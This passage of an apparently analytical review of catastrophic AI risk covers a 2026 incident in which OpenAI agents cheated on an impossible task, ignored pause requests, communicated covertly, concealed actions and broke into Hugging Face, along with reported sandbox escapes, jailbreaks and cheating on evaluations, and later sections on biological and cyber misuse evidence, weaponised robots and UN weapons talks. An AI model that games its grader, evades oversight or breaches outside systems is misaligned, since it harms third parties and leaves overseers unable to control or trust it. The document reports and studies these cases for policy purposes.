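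The impossible task explains why agents looked for shortcuts, but not why they kept going. OpenAI found that most agents already had the correct answer through cheating. Some had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days for that reason. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI clearly did not intend the agents to pursue the grader's approval at another company's expense, so the breach meets this condition in the ordinary sense of misalignment, which doesn't require the agents to have wanted power for its own sake.

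**The capability to pursue it** is the easiest condition to establish, since the attack succeeded. The agents divided up the work, and each could build on what others had found. But they also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. They were capable enough to break into a technology company, but far less capable than a system would need to be to withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

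**An environment that allows it.** OpenAI had connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service with internet access, reduced their safeguards and missed early signs of trouble. This made the environment very permissive, but only temporarily, because OpenAI could end the test runs and did so once it understood what was happening.

All three conditions were present, but no catastrophe resulted. Each condition is a matter of degree, and every serious agent incident meets all three, so the list can't distinguish a serious incident from a catastrophe. Under the panel's definition, people failed to constrain the agents for a time, though they could still stop them. The official page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, carefully describes the incident as a real-world warning of one possible route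 to loss of control.

### Poor security or a product of training?

The panel interprets the breach in two ways. Its "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The other interpretation, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

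The security reading has strong support. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", referring to the cases reported that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). An expert quoted by Scientific American also thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he said he didn't know the details of OpenAI's set-up. Recorded Future, a company that sells security services, pointed out that human attackers already used most of the same techniques.

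Evidence for the training explanation comes mainly from OpenAI. After the incident, it searched its records for signs of the same behaviour during a training run that had contributed to the research model. Complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on, and training then reinforced them. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. OpenAI had tuned its search with hindsight, which may have increased the number of cases it found but wouldn't by itself explain a rise during training. The company says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

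OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reports. This is an unusual admission, because a company would find it easier to blame a security lapse than its own training methods. Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But six days is a short time for so many messages, and the investigators depended on OpenAI for access.

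Both readings can be right. Better isolation would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but they would still have searched for a way to cheat. The disagreement is about how long better isolation will be enough. If the problem is mainly one of security, companies can fix it with known methods. But if training keeps producing agents that look for ways round their restrictions, each safeguard will have to hold against a more capable agent than the last. Narayan cites AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows about fivefold a year.

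Tucker and colleagues think the panel's emphasis on alignment shifts responsibility from companies to models. They object when the panel compares an agent's written reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in people, or describes agents as "willingly" giving up a reward for the group. They argue that an agent's written reasoning reflects what is plausible given the training data and context, and doesn't reveal a motive. The panel had stated that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour followed from corporate choices. Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel's wording was not always that careful. Their objection weakens claims about the agents' intentions but doesn't affect the record of their actions.

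They also want more attention to legal liability, since a company's misconduct is reason enough to act without any theory of catastrophe. The panel discusses liability but notes that it is hard to prove causation, decide what counts as reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one company. Liability could work well for a breach like this one, where the victim and the responsible company are both known. It would work much less well for a disaster that bankrupted the company, because the company could not pay the damages.

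### What the panel declines to predict

The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and says that no reliable estimate exists. It notes that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, while others dismiss both as highly unlikely. Gladstone AI, by contrast, published the informal estimates it had collected from company staff. The panel adds that uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will remain controllable, and that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

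Its press release is less restrained. The sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" sounds like a measured trend, but the breach shows one company's safeguards failing badly. A claim about safeguards in general needs evidence from many companies.

The panel reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, including incident reporting, outside scrutiny and several layers of protection, but makes no recommendations. It makes a good case for sharing reports across borders, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Mandatory reporting can also miss incidents. The Hugging Face breach, for example, fell below California's reporting threshold.

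### The other incidents of summer 2026

Narayan's written statement of 7 September, HCWS314, covers incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In each case, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further involvement. Across the incidents, agents got round technical controls, entered real systems they should not have reached, and set up their own ways to communicate. Some tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

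All of these incidents arose in testing or development. At the AI Security Institute, staff had deliberately given the agent internet access. In some cases the testers had set up the environment incorrectly or set an impossible task. In others they had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models continued to act on that assumption after reaching the real internet. Such a case is weak evidence of a misaligned goal, because an agent that attacks a company it has been told is fictional may be following its instructions, but the attack can still harm a real company.

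Narayan also states that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. The precautions that would have prevented the incidents were therefore mainly the developers' responsibility, and a company like Hugging Face could follow the rules and still become a victim. The British government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on building a government capability to respond to incidents involving agents. The AI Security Institute stopped the relevant work after its own incident, published an investigation and began tightening its test environments.

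More cases came to light later in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. The companies and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic. *The Decoder* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

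| Case | Harm known so far | Grade of evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Stolen credentials and limited private data | Incident without serious harm | How much damage more capable agents could do |
| Other cases in Narayan's statement | Unauthorised entry to real systems; no serious harm described | Incident without serious harm | How far faulty tests caused the behaviour |
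| ChatGPT users' images posted online | Loss of privacy | Documented harm, on a small scale | Whether similar leaks remain undiscovered |
| Tens of thousands of cases under review | None known in most | Mixture of incidents and tests of models | How many involved real systems |
| Anthropic's escape tests of its Opus 5.5 model | None reported | Test of a model | How often it would happen in ordinary use |

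The figure of tens of thousands includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Mills reports that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, all of them on tasks it couldn't solve without escaping. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. A large total can therefore come from a rare behaviour, but a rare behaviour still matters if one successful attempt can reach another company's systems.

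Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach the most severe incident the company had seen. Some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off and expect better controls to make later incidents milder. Other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how many incidents followed the new controls, how serious they were and how many test runs the companies did.

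## Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

Official assessments agree more about misuse than about most other catastrophic risks. Gladstone's plan, the *International AI Safety Report*, the EU Code, California's SB 53, the UN panel's report, and British and Chinese government documents all cover biological, chemical and cyber attacks in some form.

The criteria for misuse risk differ. In the biological tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, companies wanted to know whether a model could meaningfully help novices. SB 53 covers expert-level help with a weapon, whoever receives it. The EU Code covers greater impact as well as lower barriers, so it could include a model that doesn't help beginners but makes a trained scientist more dangerous. The World Internet Conference report rates misuse largely by harm already done. A trial with beginners is therefore good evidence for some of these purposes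 but nearly useless for others.

### Expert-level questions

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models overtook the biology experts in 2024. The best models later scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score. In a separate test on practical virology problems, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

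A high score on written questions doesn't show that the model could help someone make a weapon. An attacker would have to obtain materials, do physical work that often fails, notice mistakes and avoid getting caught, and the questions test none of this. Experts write the questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

### Trials on a computer

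*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices who could use several leading AI models with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

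On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it. The comparison is limited because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and only ten novices answered these questions. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one long virology task, where the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, AI made no clear difference. Some of its value may therefore have come from finding the right literature.

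AISI found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with a group using only the internet. Writing a feasible protocol does not show that someone could carry it out, and AISI tested only some protocols in a laboratory.

### Trials in a laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial had a much less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half the participants had the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques,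 and the people judging the samples didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success.

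Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the result supports little more than that.

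Other laboratory evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a marker substance. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. AISI reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that those who used AI more were more likely to succeed, but its published summary gives no results for a comparison group. In the larger trial, however, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. None of these trials involved chemical weapons work, so the evidence on chemistry comes mainly from question-based tests.

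### Is laboratory skill a lasting barrier?

The usual explanation for the poor results is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Consistent with this, both groups in the large trial named YouTube as their most helpful source. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to newer models, though only another trial could show whether beginners can act on the better advice.

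*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. This is expert judgement, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory work. The large trial partly supports it, since more than half the beginners learned to grow cells without AI, a task the researchers had expected to be hard. However, nearly everyone failed the core sequence, even in a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would first have to find the equipment and materials.

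Automation may lower these material barriers too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. People built the laboratory, restocked it and fixed some breakdowns. The demonstrations didn't use living cells, and Turner notes that they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work.

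*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training could benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues' trial can't test this, because they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

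The developers that added safeguards in 2025 did so without waiting for the laboratory evidence, because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Anthropic based its decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 partly on its own trials, in which AI had noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

The safeguards include training models to refuse and filtering conversations in real time. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. If each rewording of a request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 rewordings would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts also give a company more chances to notice and close the account.

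AISI has found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, for every system it has tested, but finding one now takes more effort. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model for biological requests and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Biology is among the best defended subjects, but those safeguards hardly help with open-weight models, because users can remove them. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

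Companies also choose what to compare a new model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped novices plan biological work more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. The participants did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one is useful for deciding whether a single release increases risk. But if every company did this, each could release a model slightly riskier than the last and find the increase acceptable.

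### From 2% to 6%

If AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 6% (invented numbers), the added risk to the public would depend on how many people attempted an attack.

| Number who try | Average successes without AI | Average successes with AI | Chance of at least one without AI | Chance of at least one with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 18% | 46% |
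| 100 | 2 | 6 | 87% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 600 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The last two columns matter most for a biological attack, because a single success could be a catastrophe. Some ransomware attacks will succeed anyway, and the harm comes from the extra 400.

AI could also change how many people attempt an attack. If 30 people tried instead of ten, the chance of at least one success would rise from 18% to 84%. No uplift trial measures this effect, because the researchers recruit the participants and set the task.

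The example also shows how easily a trial could miss a serious effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6%, researchers would need roughly 375 people in each group, about five times as many as in the largest laboratory trial so far.

### How quickly cyber capabilities are growing

AISI measures cyber capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. It timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and estimated their times for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

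In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time of autonomous AI cyber capability at 4.7 months since late 2024, down from AISI's estimate of eight months the previous November. The revision raises the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two British ministers to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), gave a figure of four months, which would mean eightfold growth. A separate study by Lyptus Research, involving ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

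Growth has clearly been rapid, but its exact rate is uncertain. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in spring 2026, completed nearly all of them, so the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. In July AISI also reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make some scores too high.

Simulated company networks are a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's most difficult network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. But AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching,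 and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Real companies may be harder to attack, and users of the public version would have to get past its safeguards first.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. By August 2026 suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber defence, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as urgent. Its report also includes the Hugging Face breach, which was not misuse because the agents acted on their own initiative.

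Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed.

As in other recorded cases, the attackers might have succeeded without AI. In *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co concludes from Verizon's 2026 study of more than 31,000 incidents that organisations have less time to respond, but that AI has not replaced the familiar threats.

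### Attackers or defenders?

The same AI skills can help both attackers and defenders. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, though RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that nobody disclosed how severe they were. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told Expert Insights that government teams were finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence.

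Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. A browser's maker can send an update to millions of people, but a hospital with old software and no security staff may stay exposed for months. Kendall and Jarvis say most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. AI therefore probably helps well-resourced defenders and leaves poorly resourced ones worse off, at least for now. AISI's tests can't settle the question because its simulated networks have not included active defenders.

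The time available for fixing flaws is also shrinking. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A company can restrict its most capable model, but attackers may have a similarly capable one, with no effective safeguards, about half a year later. NCSC analysts consider it highly likely that AI tools will enable more state and non-state groups to break into systems. In December 2026 the agency went further, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

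### Which category has the strongest evidence?

The evidence is strongest for cyber misuse, where it includes extensive tests of models and documented harm, the highest of the five grades of evidence. For biological misuse, the best evidence comes from experiments with human participants, in which models clearly helped with tasks done on a computer but have so far given little or no help in the laboratory. The evidence for chemical misuse is mainly tests of models.

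The ranking reflects the strength of the evidence that AI helps attackers, not the size of the danger. No AI-assisted cyberattack described here caused harm on the scale of California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the argument that one could cause a catastrophe still depends on tests and forecasts. A biological attack could kill far more people, but its harm could be documented only after it happened. Governments that want to prevent such an attack have to rely on trials and tests, which is a good reason to fund larger ones.

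## Weaponised robots and drones

Gladstone AI's 2024 plan for the US State Department listed drone swarm attacks as a catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nearly all later assessments cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, but most have no category for weaponised robots. The reasons differ between documents.

| Document | How it deals with robots and drones | Main reason it goes no further |
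|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | None of its eight headings is about them | It covers general-purpose AI |
| EU Code of Practice | Lists control of physical systems as a possible source of risk | It covers general-purpose models, and the AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Can cover a drone attack if a large model contributed and the harm was great enough | They define risk by harm and by what the model does, whatever the machine |
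| British papers | A 2023 annex leaves out battlefield drones; the AI Security Institute has no domain for robots | The annex excluded military risks; the Institute concentrates on advanced models |
| China's official framework, version 3.0 | Has a heading for robots, mostly about accidents | It treats robots mainly as products that can fail |
| World Internet Conference report | Counts robots built on frontier models as frontier AI, but has no risk area for them | It examines only non-military settings and sorts risks by impact |
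| UN scientific panel | Omits lethal autonomous weapons | Its mandate is limited to non-military AI |

The military exclusions explain why the assessments leave out an army's drones, but not why they have no heading for a terrorist's drone or a hijacked delivery robot. Those cases are easy to overlook because most of the assessments start from large models, while the software that steers a drone to its target can be small and specialised.

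"Weaponised robots" can mean military weapons that choose their own targets, cheap drones used by criminals or terrorists, or civilian robots that an attacker has taken over through their software. The evidence is very different in each case.

### Armies' autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the user probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Government experts in the UN talks have provisionally agreed on a similar description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

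The important word is "select", which covers a drone sent to find and destroy any tank in a valley but not a missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a pilot.

Jamming gives armies a reason to hand more of the attack to software. An ordinary attack drone depends on a radio link to its pilot and may crash if the enemy breaks the link. In one Ukrainian operation near the Russian border, jammers stopped two such drones, so the next crew tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. These newer AI-guided drones can fly the last stretch to a target on their own, but the pilot still picks the target, which is the choice that matters most under the ICRC's definition.

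Accounts differ on how often weapons make that choice themselves. The ICRC calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports growing alarm over their use in conflicts including Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances. The activists' estimate is probably more reliable, because they want a treaty urgently and have little reason to play down the problem.

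Autonomous strikes are also hard to verify. Wreckage and video can show that a drone hit someone, but usually not whether an operator approved the target. In 2021, for example, experts monitoring UN sanctions reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been among the weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The experts did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target in that battle, or that it had killed anyone, but many news stories called this the first time a machine had decided to kill.

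Of the three threats, the evidence is strongest for AI-guided drones in war, because people have used them in real attacks. The evidence that weapons choose whom to kill is weaker, and none of these accounts describes a single autonomous attack on a catastrophic scale.

### Criminals and terrorists with cheap drones

*Countering the Swarm* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that cheap drones have ended the United States' near monopoly on precision strikes. Armed groups benefited early. In 2016 and 2017, several years before ChatGPT, Islamic State fighters in Mosul used manually piloted commercial quadcopters to drop small bombs.

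AI's contribution to drone attacks is hard to isolate. Criminal gangs have carried out documented drone attacks, but these provide little evidence of AI's effect if a person could have flown the same drone to the same place. To measure uplift, researchers would need to know what AI adds to what a trained pilot can already do with a cheap drone.

The most important effect of AI might be to let a small group launch many more drones at once. Suppose five people can fly five drones at once, and a power station's defences stop 90% of them. On average, half a drone gets through. If software lets the same five people launch 500 drones and the defences still stop 90%, 50 get through. These figures are invented, and in practice the defences would probably stop a smaller share of a large swarm, because they could run out of ammunition or time.

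Smith, a fellow at the American Foreign Policy Council, warns that fast, coordinated drone swarms could overwhelm defences at sites such as power grids and airports, and that states and non-state groups now have an advantage over conventional forces. This is expert judgement about what drones make possible, not evidence that a terrorist group can already buy, arm and coordinate hundreds of them.

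Tests of frontier models might not reveal the threat from weaponised drones. A gang could use a large model to write the control software and then fly the drones without the model, or use a small vision program that no frontier AI law covers. California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably exclude the attack if the gang ordered it directly.

### Civilian robots taken over through software

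In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, RAND researchers Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument about hijacked robots. They begin with the growing number of self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots, all of which have digital controls that an attacker might break into. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can, might make it possible to break into many at once and direct them intelligently. Millions of robots could then be "one software update or hack away" from serving an enemy.

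A flaw shared by many robots turns a crime into a possible catastrophe. If an attacker needs a day to break into each robot separately, taking over 10,000 would take about 27 years. But if they all run the same flawed software, one method might work on the whole fleet.

The damage a hacked robot can do also depends on its body. A robot vacuum cleaner can do little, but a humanoid robot with agile hands can open doors, carry explosives or attack someone. Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. They see these robots as a kind of insider threat, because the owner has already let them into the home or workplace.

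The most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the motorways and driverless trains block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity. The attacker could be a hostile state or a misaligned AGI. If it were an AGI, the event would be a loss of control rather than misuse, although the damage would be the same.

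The threat section consists almost entirely of what "might" or "could" happen, and it reports no case of anyone hijacking a fleet. The factual parts are the growth in robots and AI use, the general vulnerability of connected machines, and the size of the possible targets. The catastrophe also depends on AGI, and Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when that will arrive. They list catastrophic damage only for organised groups and states. For individuals, the worst outcome they list is a mass-casualty event.

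In a 2024 laboratory test, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving car, all controlled by language models, to take harmful actions that their safeguards should have blocked. This is a test of models, the fourth of the five grades of evidence. It shows that a chatbot's weaknesses can carry over to a machine that moves, but misusing a robot one already has access to is much easier than taking over thousands of robots that belong to other people.

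Vermeer and colleagues propose protection in layers: safe design, then security, then law. They suggest giving a robot only the functions its job requires, so that a machine for cleaning floors has no arms. Other options include:

- keeping AGI out of robots' control systems and using specialised AI instead
- allowing software updates only at authorised wired charging stations
- requiring an encrypted channel through which an authorised person can steer or stop a robot
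- banning weaponised, generally capable robots from civilian use

Some of these measures have weaknesses. Wired updates make it harder to hijack a robot on the street, but they would not help if an attacker had corrupted the manufacturer's official update. An emergency channel gives attackers another way in if its encryption fails. Every lost function also has an economic cost. For example, a care robot with a weak grip is less dangerous but may not be able to lift a patient. Vermeer and colleagues accept that few, if any, restrictions on combinations of capabilities would avoid this trade-off. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, where ordinary security practices could be enough if companies applied them properly.

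There is a case for starting early even without much confidence in the port scenario, because designs and standards are easier to change before millions of robots are in use, and better security would also protect owners from ordinary criminals. Banning whole classes of civilian robots would need stronger evidence.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that members at the December 2021 review conference agreed to keep talking but not to negotiate a treaty. The next review conference, in November 2026, had a similar outcome.

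The preceding months had looked more promising. In August the ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), praised a draft set of elements for an agreement, saying it reflected areas where states' views had converged. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September, according to a UN transcript. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, treats as evidence of broad support for controls. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years.

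The legal dispute is about whether the existing laws of war are enough. Russia argues that they already govern autonomous technology, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Most participating governments reply that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both sides can accept that targeting civilians is illegal, but they disagree about whether the law should also ban certain machines in advance or require meaningful human control over each use of force.

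In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes a text from about 2 a.m. on the last night that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters also reported that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome.

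The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, and any of them can still refuse. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Both assessments are defensible, because the group's previous mandate produced only a set of elements for an instrument, so drafting one would be progress, but states have not committed to a treaty.

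Estimates of support for a treaty are also uncertain. Reuters puts it at around 100 countries. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar figure, but Jurist describes those 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Some observers suggest moving the talks to a forum without a consensus rule, where a majority could adopt a treaty, though probably without the countries that make many of the weapons.

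### Should weaponised robots have their own category?

The best argument against a separate category is that other bodies already work on military AI. Besides the CCW talks, the Dutch foreign ministry launched GC REAIM, a commission on military AI that published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025). SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that since 2023 governments have also paid more attention to military AI other than autonomous weapons, including at the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Diplomats and military lawyers are better placed to judge weaponised robots and drones than experts on chatbots. A scientific report that covered these weapons might also lose the backing of governments that can agree on biological misuse but not on drones.

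Many of the remaining cases can fit into existing categories. Taking over a fleet of delivery robots is a cyberattack with physical effects, and an AI system directing robots against its operators' wishes is a case of loss of control. On this view, the robot is only the means of doing harm, like the computer in a ransomware attack, and doesn't need its own category.

But arms control covers less than this argument suggests. The CCW talks concern weapons that select their own targets, so they don't cover a terrorist's remotely piloted drone or a hijacked household robot. Vermeer and colleagues exclude robots that an enemy state builds and deploys in war. Wider efforts on military AI also have gaps. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the two countries stayed out of one such agreement.

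General-purpose models are also starting to control machines. Qiao and colleagues describe robots, vehicles and industrial equipment as a way for frontier AI to act in the physical world, and cite a BMW factory's use of humanoid robots as an example. A company that tests its model only through text and code could miss how the model behaves when it controls a robot.

An army's drones need rules of war and a hacked care robot needs a security update, so it makes more sense to treat them separately than to put all weaponised robots in one category. Armies' weapons can be left to arms control, and hijacked robots can be added to the scenarios that AI companies already have to write. Under the EU Code, for example, a company whose model will control warehouse robots could test whether an attacker can turn them against the staff, as part of its assessment of cyber offence or loss of control. Cheap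 drones in criminal hands would still need other measures, such as airspace rules and physical defences, because an attacker may not use a frontier model.

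## Manipulation of people

Official assessments differ more on manipulation than on cyberattacks or biological weapons. They classify it as anything from a weapon to a threat to information, and some leave it out of their definition of catastrophe.

| Document | Where it puts manipulation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's 2024 plan | A weapon | The category implies intent, but one of its examples, dependence on a chatbot, needs none |
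| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, with related evidence under autonomy and loss of control | Influence without the person's full awareness; no minimum scale |
| EU Code of Practice | A systemic risk of its own | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers; deception is one possible means |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A prohibited practice | Actual or likely significant harm; one victim is enough, and so is a manipulative effect without intent |
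| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Outside the definition of catastrophe | Swinging an election doesn't count, whatever the method |
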